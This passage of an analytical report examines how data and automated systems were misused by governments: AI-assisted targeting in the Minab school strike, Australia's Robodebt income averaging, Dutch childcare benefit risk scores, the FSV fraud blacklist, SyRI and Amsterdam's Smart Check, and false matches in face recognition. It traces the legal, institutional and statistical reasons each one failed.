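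The Decoder describes the war as the first in which the US military used AI for target selection on a large scale. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told the House Armed Services Committee in May that Maven's users had increased fourfold and its daily AI data consumption eightfold. Stanley presented this as a success because the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's area had fallen from weeks to hours. These figures do not show how much of the time saved had previously been spent on checking.

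The commanders at Central Command had warnings and chose to proceed, so this was not function creep in Koops's sense. Institutional pressure explains that choice better than speed or opacity does, because there was a deadline, the warnings came before the strike, and a proper check was feasible. Opacity did contribute in one respect, because the people preparing targets could not see the 2019 note and more time with the official database would not have revealed it.

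### The inquiry and the response

Within a week of the strike, the military had finished the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, which cover basic questions such as whether a strike hit its intended target. Those stages indicated that the United States had hit the school. The third stage is a review of all the relevant intelligence, usually by DIA analysts. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this third stage by early July, which they called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

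A US official gave CNN a different explanation. The Pentagon had appointed a general from outside Central Command to investigate, and the official said this inquiry replaced the third stage because it had to be independent of every agency involved in the strike. That is a reasonable argument for excluding the DIA, whose data was at fault, but it does not explain why Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews with the service members involved. Commanders were still launching strikes and could have learned from the interviews.

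The general submitted findings in April. The official said Central Command then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of potential missteps. Lawmakers demanded the results in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The report had by then been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). On 9 November the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing.

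That day Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced articles of impeachment against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. One article cited the school and alleged that Hegseth's changes to the Pentagon's civilian-protection systems had contributed to the deaths. An inspector general had found that the military no longer had the people or tools to meet two federal requirements on civilian harm, and Bloomberg's sources listed the staff cuts among the gaps behind the strike. The cuts did not cause the error in the record, which was years older, but they may help explain why nobody caught it in February.

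Congress has paid more attention to AI since the strike, though unevenly. Mike Rogers, the chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* that he did not know whether a person always approved strikes, adding "I'm not looking for detail like that." At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports this warning regardless of what the software did, because the people who approved it had notice that their information was old.

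The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reached a harsher conclusion in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. The mission said the school was the intended point of impact, and that those responsible had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian site. The finding about intent fits the account of mistaken identity, since planners who thought the building was military would have aimed at it. Whether they were reckless depends on what they knew. The bypassed warnings are the best public evidence that they were, although a warning that data is old is less specific than a warning that a target may be a school.

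### Should AI check the intelligence?

Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times they hoped that connected databases and more AI would reduce errors. A program could check each target against public services such as Google Maps and send anything suspicious to a person. After that report, the Pentagon announced an initiative on agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The Decoder describes the initiative as a similar move.

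There is a good case for using software to check target lists. The clues at Minab were public, and a program could search for similar ones at every listed site each night, without the limits of human attention or staffing. A tool that can only flag reasons to doubt a target is also less dangerous than one that proposes targets.

In a hypothetical list of 1,000 sites, 10 are actually civilian. The program correctly flags nine of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 990, so analysts have 108 sites to examine. Examining these at half an hour each would take 54 hours, which seven analysts could finish in one shift. Examining the whole list would take 500 hours.

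But only one flag in 12 would be right. Commanders in a hurry might start to ignore the flags, much as commanders bypassed the database warnings before Minab. The tenth civilian site could also be in more danger than before, because analysts would have less reason to examine a target the program had passed. For the remedy to work, a flag would have to stop a strike until a named person had resolved it, which requires a rule about authority that software cannot supply.

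The program would also need sources independent of the target database. Maven's display draws on that database, so the two would agree even if the database were wrong, as when several parts of the Patriot system reported the same false missile. Public maps are more independent, though an enemy could add false schools to them to protect real bases. The legal site Lawfare objects more broadly that AI spreads the effects of bad data at unprecedented speed and scale while encouraging overconfidence. On that view, the Pentagon should repair its records before it adds more software that depends on them. Linking the analyst's tool to the target database would have shown the 2019 note to the people who needed it, without requiring AI.

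The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a source other than AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would guard against one AI system confirming another's mistake, but it might not have saved the school. If the site came from the old target list, as Albergotti's sources believe, it may not have counted as AI-generated. Even if it did, the most obvious non-AI source to check was the database that still listed the school as a naval base.

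## Robodebt: income averaging as proof of debt in Australia

For years, Australia's welfare authorities used tax records to choose which benefit payments to investigate. From 2015 they spread each person's recorded earnings evenly over the year and treated the result as proof that the person owed money. This was the same kind of mistake as at Minab, where the target record was good enough to list a place for investigation but not to justify a strike. The Australian scheme, which became known as Robodebt, involved no machine learning. It ran until November 2019, and the government unlawfully claimed money from about 433,000 people.

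### From a reason to investigate to proof of debt

Benefits such as Newstart, then the main unemployment payment, depended on a person's earnings each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink, the payments service of the Department of Human Services, while employers reported yearly totals to the tax office. The department had compared the two sets of figures since 2004. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, put the number of discrepancies at roughly 300,000 a year. Staff ranked them by risk and investigated about 20,000. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if the difference remained unexplained, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after this investigation.

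According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, the department sent people the employer's figure and told them to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, or agreed that the figure was right, the system divided it evenly over the period of employment the employer had given and calculated a debt from the result. It could also add a 10% penalty. The department no longer used its legal powers to get pay records from employers, so people had to find the evidence themselves or accept the debt. In a 2017 paper, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office described this as a shift in "the quality of information on which it is prepared to make a decision".

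Before Robodebt, officers had used income averaging in limited circumstances, often when the recipient agreed that it reflected their real earnings. Averaging is accurate for someone on a steady wage, but Robodebt extended it to casual workers and people who had worked for only part of the year.

The department made this change before it had the software. From July 2015, staff applied the new approach by hand to about 100,000 discrepancies. The online system started a year later with 1,000 cases, and from September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week. Automation allowed the department to repeat an existing error as many times in a week as it had once investigated cases in a year.

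### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and spends the other half on benefits with no earnings. They report this honestly. In a simplified income test, the first A$100 earned in a fortnight does not affect the benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
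|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | no benefit paid | A$0 |
| Reduction under averaging | no benefit paid | A$450 |

The employer's total of A$26,000 is correct, and so is everything the person reported. But averaging assigns A$1,000 of earnings to each fortnight when the person earned nothing, so A$450 of each of those payments, half of the A$900 above the free amount, is wrongly treated as overpaid. Over 13 fortnights this produces a false debt of A$5,850, which the 10% penalty would raise to A$6,435.

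One of the complaints that Glenn investigated involved a sum close to this figure. Ms H left her employer in November 2010, moved house and claimed benefit, but the tax data showed her working there for the entire financial year. She did not answer the first letter, and the department demanded A$5,874.53. She sent in bank statements and her employment contract, but an officer wrongly decided that she had worked all year, and a debt collector asked her to pay immediately. She could not get payslips because the business had changed hands several times. The department eventually reduced her debt to zero.

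People who replied could still receive an incorrect debt. Mr S, a casual security guard, confirmed his yearly income online because the figure was correct. He received a debt of A$3,777.43, which also fell to zero after he gave more details of his earnings.

Averaging could also understate a debt. If someone had no earnings in the first half of the year and then hid A$600 a fortnight while on benefit, they would owe A$3,250. Averaging would halve their fortnightly earnings and produce a debt of A$1,300. Glenn asked the department whether it had modelled how many debts it was likely to overstate and how many to understate, and it had not.

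The department was also applying the method to weaker cases. It had already investigated the riskiest 20,000 or so discrepancies for each year, which the Royal Commission thought had probably yielded most of the money. Yet it planned 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years, as if hundreds of thousands of discrepancies would prove to be debts. Each match was now weaker evidence of a debt, as when a detector is moved to a population with fewer true cases, but the department gave it more weight.

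In a 2015 pilot, only about 40% of people contacted the department, which indicated that the system would have to use averaging for most of the rest. The Royal Commission concluded that, at full scale, 60% of reviews could be expected to produce probably inaccurate debts. The outcome was worse, and by 27 January 2017, 76% of the people whose cases had gone through the online system (99,404 people) had debts based on averaging.

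### Savings in the budget

Scott Morrison, who became social services minister in December 2014, publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat" and wanted his portfolio to help balance the budget. Officials at Human Services developed the Robodebt proposal in this political context. The May 2015 budget included it in a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

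The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, 39 times the old yearly number. According to the Royal Commission, the department deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people to respond online.

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that income averaging might be inconsistent with legislation that required the use of actual fortnightly income. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said that the law would have to change. By 3 March, the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would stay the same. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes the Royal Commission's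 finding that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why the legal position had reversed.

Robodebt therefore fits Koops's definition of function creep in an unusual way. The change was sudden and deliberate, but the proposal that ministers approved described it as no change.

After the launch, managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes a press release from November 2016 in which Alan Tudge, the human services minister, celebrated 20,000 reviews a week, "a jump from 20,000 a year". Staff raised concerns throughout that year, but the briefings to Tudge omitted them. In January 2017 a Centrelink worker told a journalist that colleagues had warned of incorrect debts. Tudge dictated a response in less than 15 minutes that did not address the warnings. A whistleblower reported that officers were not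 allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided.

There is strong evidence that institutional pressure drove the scheme. The warnings came before the launch, and the savings target explains why managers ignored them. The same department had used the same tax data much more carefully for a decade before the target existed.

The department lacked the staff to examine some 280,000 discrepancies a year. Glenn thought it entirely reasonable to ask people to explain them. The department could have automated its letters and still required evidence of actual fortnightly pay before raising a debt. That would have been a legitimate expansion of data matching, though it would probably have saved much less money.

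### What the Ombudsman missed

In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to Tudge explaining how averaging produced inaccurate debts. Newspapers soon published many examples. The Ombudsman's investigation in early 2017 was one of the best opportunities to end the scheme.

It did improve the process, as the department began sending letters by registered post and stopped adding the penalty automatically. Glenn also criticised the department for expecting people to find pay records from several years earlier, when the tax office required people with simple affairs to keep theirs for only two. But he concluded that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available" to the department. This was true only in the narrow sense that the system followed its own rules, because the department couldn't tell from yearly income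 alone what someone had earned in a given fortnight.

Glenn was also reassured that about 20% of people contacted turned out to have no debt, about the same share as under the manual process. That comparison doesn't show that the debts of the other 80% were as sound as before, because officers using the manual process could get evidence from employers before raising a debt, whereas under Robodebt many people had not replied.

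Officials misled the Ombudsman's office about whether averaging was legal. The Department of Social Services supplied a new in-house opinion that allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. When the office asked about earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and said that Human Services had since changed the process to address the concerns raised in it. The Royal Commission found this explanation untrue. The Ombudsman's report did not address whether averaging was lawful, but ministers then cited it as proof of lawfulness.

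Two years later the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019), by then Michael Manthorpe, welcomed "significant progress" on the recommendations. Human Services had dissuaded his office from mentioning legality in that report too.

### How the courts ended it

People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won because tribunal members held that averaging alone could not prove what someone had earned. The department did not appeal against these decisions, which would have required a higher level of the tribunal to rule on the method. It followed the tribunal's directions in those cases and kept averaging in others. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt were unlikely to hear about them. Outside solicitors reached the same conclusion as the tribunal members in August 2018, but nobody finalised their draft advice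 or acted on it.

Two Federal Court cases led the government to stop treating averaged income as sufficient proof of debt. In the first, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that the debt had no legal basis. The department recalculated it as nil, hoping to end the case without a ruling, but also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence of a steady income. The government then settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared that averaged data alone could not prove a debt. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became final, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged data. Recipients began a class action the same day.

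*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the judgment that approved the first settlement of the class action, reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. The government had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It had promised refunds in 2020, and the settlement added A$112 million.

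These figures include all the money the government claimed without a legal basis, even where people did owe it. When officials recalculated the debts by other means, they found that some people owed at least as much as the government had collected from them. But without pay evidence, the government could not distinguish these people from Ms H.

### The second settlement, corruption findings and reform

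In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" was more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then revealed thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action tried to reopen the settlement, alleging that certain officials had known Robodebt was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

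The government agreed to a new settlement in September 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. It provides up to A$475 million in compensation on top of the earlier A$112 million. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each before A$35 million goes to the company that funded the litigation. Many will get much less, because they can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 or A$1,000 instead of proving their losses. The settlement also compensates people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. The last payments are due by the end of July 2028.

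Altogether, the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily. The package that included it was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

No trial tested the new allegations, although Beach considered the case against the officials stronger from 2017 onwards, once the problems were apparent. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people it had investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officers while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared in 2015, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It referred neither to prosecutors, because key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal trial. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports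 that the commission made no finding of corruption against the other four, who included Morrison.

The corruption findings don't fit Murphy's choice between a stuff-up and a conspiracy very well. Two officials deceived colleagues or overseers at crucial points, but the scheme also depended on many other people who had reason to doubt it but did not look further.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit the systems that make them. The framework would include plain explanations, a clear route to review and published algorithms. The commission also recommended that Cabinet proposals include the relevant legal advice, that the tribunal publish important first-level decisions and that officials have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. Services Australia, the successor to Human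 Services, says the government accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had implemented recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. Those changes should make it harder to repeat the deceptions of 2015 and 2017. But in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions.

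### Opacity without machine learning

Anyone who knew Robodebt's formula could check a debt by hand, but the debt notices did not explain the calculation, and the Royal Commission found that nobody could understand how the department had arrived at its figures. Ms D, another person who complained to the Ombudsman, had her payslips and a diary of her working hours but could not see how to enter her fortnightly earnings. She asked for a reassessment online and said she received a text message at 2 a.m. the next morning saying that the decision stood. An officer later looked at her payslips and reduced the debt from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21.

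Experts and other parts of government also had trouble seeing what was happening. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who wrote about averaging in 2017, recalled in Austaxpolicy that he had thought Centrelink "couldn't possibly have done that". The tax office, which supplied the data, tried to learn more about how Human Services was using it, but the department was not open about this. The opacity came from missing explanations, unpublished tribunal decisions and withheld legal advice, not from the complexity of the software.

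The formula's simplicity helped the scheme's opponents. The Council of Social Service identified the central flaw about three months after the full launch, and a flaw in a machine-learned fraud score would have been much harder to find. The department still kept using averaging for almost three more years. Publishing the algorithm in 2016 would have helped people challenge their own debts, but the government could have kept settling those challenges one at a time. Publishing the 2014 legal advice, or the tribunal decisions that rejected averaging, would probably have done more to stop the scheme, because they showed that the method was unlawful for everyone without a steady income.

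## Dutch welfare fraud risk scores

The Dutch tax authority used a model to choose which childcare benefit claims to check, and unlike Robodebt, this model had learned from past cases. Neither the officials reviewing a claim nor the parents who made it knew why the model had picked it. The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines the model in detail but treats it as only one part of what went wrong.

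### How the model chose claims

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare for about 583,000 households. It pays in advance and works out the final amount later, so a family that has received too much must repay the excess. The tax authority's benefits office began using its "risk classification model" in 2013, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The office's director said the model was meant to catch mistakes early and spare parents large repayments.

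Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. Each indicator contributed points, and the total became a risk score between 0 and 1. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and held back the highest-scoring ones for human review.

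The data protection authority heard two descriptions of the cut-off. An employee said that reviewers received the 100 highest-scoring applications. The benefits office said that reviewers checked almost everything above 0.8, then added the highest scores below it. Selection depended partly on rank in both accounts, so reviewers could have received just as many "high-risk" files even if parents had stopped making mistakes. The tax authority believed that incorrect applications had become rarer because of public information and a better application form. If so, a flag would have become weaker evidence of an error, but a reviewer could not have seen that from a single file.

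The software did not show reviewers which indicators had produced a score, so they couldn't tell when they had resolved whatever had raised it. If the problem was a distant childcare centre, a parent's work address might have explained it, but for a reviewer who didn't know the reason, the cautious course was to ask for more documents. Withholding the reason can help a reviewer look at a file with an open mind, but these reviewers already knew that the system had selected the claim.

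### Citizenship as a risk indicator

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The benefits office had a legitimate reason to hold this information, because a foreigner's right to benefits can depend on nationality and residence status. The tax authority had obtained nationality data both to grant benefits and to check claims. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, and it used citizenship only as a sign that a claim might be wrong, not to test whether the applicant qualified.

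The director said that being a non-citizen raised the risk score but could not produce a high one by itself. On the May 2018 scorecard, the two possible answers for citizenship were nine points apart, but that gap doesn't show how many parents would have escaped review without the indicator. The Dutch government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. This is unconvincing, since two applicants who differed only in citizenship would have received different scores. The data protection authority found the practice unnecessary and discriminatory.

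A model of this kind can also reinforce its own bias. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign applicants both make mistakes 10% of the time. Reviewers check 100 Dutch applications and 300 foreign ones, and find 10 and 30 mistakes. If developers then treat every unchecked application as correct, the error rate appears to be 1% for Dutch applicants and 3% for foreign applicants. A model trained on those figures would rate foreign applicants as three times as risky. Whether this happened in the Dutch model depends on how staff chose its training examples.

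The indicator was dropped in October 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors, not because of a decision that it was unlawful. In July 2017, the tax authority had told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks and that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities. In April 2019, the director conceded that the first statement had been incomplete and the second incorrect. In January 2020, the benefits system still held second nationalities for 110,000 Dutch citizens. Nextens, a Dutch tax publication, reports that the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its handling of nationality data.

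### From a check to full recovery

According to the tax authority, selection had limited consequences. A reviewer might delay payment and ask for documents, and if these were in order, the parent received the benefit with any arrears. Amnesty International describes a much harsher process, in which the authority suspended payments and demanded more evidence but often refused to say what was missing or wrong. Reviewers could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. The authority could recover everything it had paid if the childcare contract lacked a signature or the parent had not paid their own contribution in full and on time.

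The poorest families owed the most because they had received the most. If childcare cost €15,000 a year, the state would reimburse a low-income family up to 96%, or €14,400, leaving the family to pay €600. If the family paid €200 less than its share, the state could demand the whole €14,400 back. A high-income family with the same bill would have received about €5,000 and could have to repay that amount.

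The authority then treated the size of the debt as evidence of intent. If someone already labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, or had received more than €10,000 in a year, officials automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence". That record barred the parent from repaying in instalments. The €3,000 threshold existed only to speed up decisions on thousands of requests for payment plans, but officials were using it to judge people's honesty.

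The model selected some parents for review, but a review could ruin them because of the recovery rules. Under those rules, even a perfectly accurate model would have exposed families to huge debts for trivial mistakes. If the authority had recovered only the amount a parent had been overpaid, a wrongful selection would usually have meant a delay and some paperwork.

The authority also had a financial incentive to find fraud, because it had to show that its new detection methods recovered enough money to cover their cost. Political pressure had been growing since 2011 and increased after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria to register for Dutch benefits and collected the money itself.

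Officials also selected people without the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. A separate team investigated organised fraud, often by childcare providers. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that this team occasionally looked up the model's scores to see whether many of the people involved in a case were high-risk. The team was therefore using scores designed to decide which forms to check first as supporting information in its fraud investigations.

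### How a list of fraud signals spread

The authority's central list of suspicions, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), grew out of a log that its Rotterdam-area office had developed from 2002. Other offices adopted the log, and in November 2013 the authority replaced it with a national application. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), 160 employees received access on the first day, about 400 more received it by the end of the year, and more than 5,000 had it by May 2019.

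FSV's contents also expanded, eventually reaching about 542,000 entries on at least 244,273 people, including children and an estimated 1,500 victims of fraud. Some entries recorded proven fraud, while others recorded anonymous tips, police reports or tax returns picked out by selection rules. Staff also logged requests for information from municipalities, the police and other public bodies, reasoning that a person who interested another agency might deserve the tax authority's attention too.

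Several departments, including debt collection and criminal investigation, consulted the FSV list, and staff used it when exchanging information with other public bodies. In 2013 the authority also used it to supply initial data for the childcare benefit risk model. To the extent that those entries were unproven, the model's initial data consisted of suspicions.

When an employee added an entry about someone, FSV showed how many entries that person already had. The idea was that one entry meant little, but two could justify a closer look. However, entries were not always independent evidence of fraud. Two entries could consist of a municipality's routine question about someone's income and a jealous neighbour's tip. One employee said that tips about a neighbour's big car were untrue nine times out of ten, but staff registered them anyway.

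Many entries were also marked as fraud when nobody had established it. The department handling individual taxpayers ticked the fraud box by default when it uploaded tax returns in bulk, because about 80% of the returns it reviewed needed correcting. An employee acknowledged that an incorrect return is not necessarily fraudulent, and staff had assumed that nothing would be done with the tick. But the tax authority automatically refused some people payment plans or debt settlements because they were on the list. Front-desk staff could see whether someone was listed, but not why.

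People on the list usually did not know they were on it. Letters asking them for more information did not mention FSV, and a formal request to see their data would not have revealed the entry. An internal privacy check found serious problems in April 2018, but the authority switched FSV off only in February 2020, after journalists started asking about it.

The data protection authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million for six violations, according to EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*. The minister did not dispute the facts.

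| Violation | Fine | What the investigation found |
|---|---|---|
| No legal basis | €1 million | No law specifically allowed such an extensive list |
| No clear purpose set in advance | €750,000 | Departments used the list in different ways and stored whatever seemed relevant |
| Incorrect and outdated data | €750,000 | Suspicions often stayed on the list after staff had found no fraud |
| Data kept too long | €250,000 | Entries went back to 2000 |
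| Poor security | €500,000 | About 3,700 employees had access they did not need |
| Late privacy advice | €450,000 | The authority waited over a year to consult its internal privacy supervisor |

FSV fits Koops's definition of function creep better than the military cases or Robodebt do. It grew from a regional log to a national blacklist over more than a decade, and the minutes of the authority's anti-fraud management team contain no mention of this growth. FSV's vague purpose was part of the problem, because it could seem to cover almost any new use.

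### The SyRI judgment

Unlike FSV, which spread without a law to authorise it, System Risk Indication (SyRI) had its own legislation. DutchNews.nl's *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020) reports that officials at the social affairs ministry devised SyRI in 2014 and that four local authorities used it to list people suspected of fraud. SyRI linked separate agencies' records on matters such as work, benefits, taxes and housing, and a risk model searched the combined data for patterns that might indicate fraud. A match led to a report that the person was worth investigating.

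Civil-society groups challenged the legislation, and The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that it breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The court accepted that the state had a legitimate interest in fighting fraud, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that interest and the intrusion into people's lives.

Secrecy was central to the court's reasoning. The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the people affected nor the court could verify how SyRI reached its results. Liberties' *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR* reports that the court also found a substantial risk of discrimination, because the authorities used SyRI in so-called problem neighbourhoods. The court did not need proof that SyRI had discriminated, which matters because people who suspect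 an opaque system of discrimination rarely have access to the evidence that would prove it.

The ruling also applied to the legislation as a whole, so the Dutch government could not keep using SyRI by settling individual cases, as the Australian government had done with Robodebt.

### Do officials defer to algorithms?

Experiments in the Netherlands offer limited support for the explanation the scandal seems to suggest, that officials trusted a computer too much. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked participants to make decisions about teachers' contracts. Participants saw a prediction of the teachers' performance, which the researchers attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on it. If participants had automation bias, they should have followed the algorithm more often than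 the expert.

They did not in either the first study, with 605 participants, or the second, with 904. The second study also tested "selective adherence", the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants followed negative predictions more often when these matched stereotypes about a teacher's ethnic group, but whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

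The third study repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. It again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination. That is plausible, though some may also have taken more care to appear fair because they knew researchers were watching.

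These null results show that people did not prefer an algorithm to an expert, but they may have deferred to both equally without checking either carefully. The West Point cadets also treated human and machine advisers much the same. The experiments gave participants contrary evidence, whereas Dutch benefit reviewers got a file without being told why it had been selected. Missing information, harsh rules and pressure to recover money therefore seem more likely to have caused the harm in the childcare cases than any special faith in computers.

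### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's city government developed Smart Check, a model meant to be more accurate and less biased than caseworkers at picking out welfare applications that needed investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes how the developers left out nationality, gender and age, chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect, and consulted outside experts. They also consulted a council that included welfare recipients, and the council opposed the project.

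Leaving out nationality did not remove the bias, because other facts about a person can be correlated with nationality. In early tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The team reweighted the training examples, and the gap narrowed. But when the city piloted the model on real applications in 2023, it was instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. The pilot also gave little sign that the model chose cases better than caseworkers did.

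The city abandoned Smart Check that year. It could do so easily because caseworkers still had their existing process and the city had decided in advance to measure wrongful flags by group. A developer who had tested only on historical data would have thought the problem was solved. The national tax authority, in contrast, had made its model part of routine work and had to recover money to justify its methods.

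Sania and colleagues also examined Smart Check for features that can enable authoritarian practices. They compared how systems were designed and deployed, and explicitly left aside differences in scale and impact. The impact of a pilot that a city ended after finding bias differs greatly from that of a system that remained in use for years while officials gave its overseers incorrect answers. Welfare recipients raised the more basic objection that even an unbiased model would have directed more suspicion at people who needed help.

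### Compensation and public registers

The Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. Amnesty International reports that 42,000 parents had come forward by June 2021, of whom 19,000 had received that amount or more. Nearly 70,000 had applied when registration closed at the end of 2023. Officials had to assess each case, often from poor records. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that the government could no longer establish why a large share of the people in FSV had been listed. Amnesty International objected that the payments did not specifically compensate people for discrimination.

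In December 2022 the government opened a public register where agencies can describe the algorithms they use. In *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems across 70 organisations and found that only 5% of them were in the register by then. An accurate entry for the childcare model could have alerted parents and journalists to the citizenship indicator years earlier. The register would have helped less with FSV, which was mainly a database and might not have counted as an algorithm.

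The tax authority remained under intensified privacy supervision in 2026. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reassessed how the tax authority organises data protection in *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026). On 8 May a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline on NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* page.

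## Face recognition and number-plate readers in policing and immigration enforcement

Face-recognition software, like the Dutch risk models, gives people a score, which measures how closely their photograph resembles another. American police have arrested people based on a high score, although under their own rules it is only a lead. US immigration officers scan faces in the street with an app built on systems designed for border crossings. Number-plate cameras have exceeded their original use because the towns that own them let other agencies search the data.

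### Why the size of the photo collection matters

Face recognition software converts each face into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are. It counts two photos as a match if their similarity score is above a set threshold. One-to-one matching makes a single comparison, for example between a traveller and the photo in their passport. One-to-many matching compares one face with every photo in a collection.

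Each photo added to the collection being searched is another chance of a false match. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, a search of *N* photos of other people will produce *N*/1,000,000 false matches on average. At a departure gate, the collection can be as small as one photo of each of the 300 people booked on the flight, which gives about 0.0003 false matches per search. Checking all 300 passengers on each flight would produce about one false match every 11 flights.

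Police and immigration collections are much larger. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that the one used in St. Louis has more than 250,000 mug shots. Straight Arrow News' *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images* reports that the databases behind the immigration app hold 200 million images, while Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports more than 1.2 billion.

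| Photos searched | False matches per search, at one per million comparisons | Error rate needed for one false match in 100 searches |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.0003 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 250,000 | 0.25 | 1 in 25 million |
| 200 million | 200 | 1 in 20 billion |
| 1.2 billion | 1,200 | 1 in 120 billion |

To cut false matches from 200 per search to one per 100 searches, an agency would have to raise the match threshold until the software was 20,000 times less likely to confuse two people. The software would then miss more true matches, especially in dark or blurred photos.

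These figures are only illustrations. A collection may contain several photos of the same person, an app may search only part of it, and good software may make far fewer errors than one per million. Software is also more likely to mix up people who look alike.

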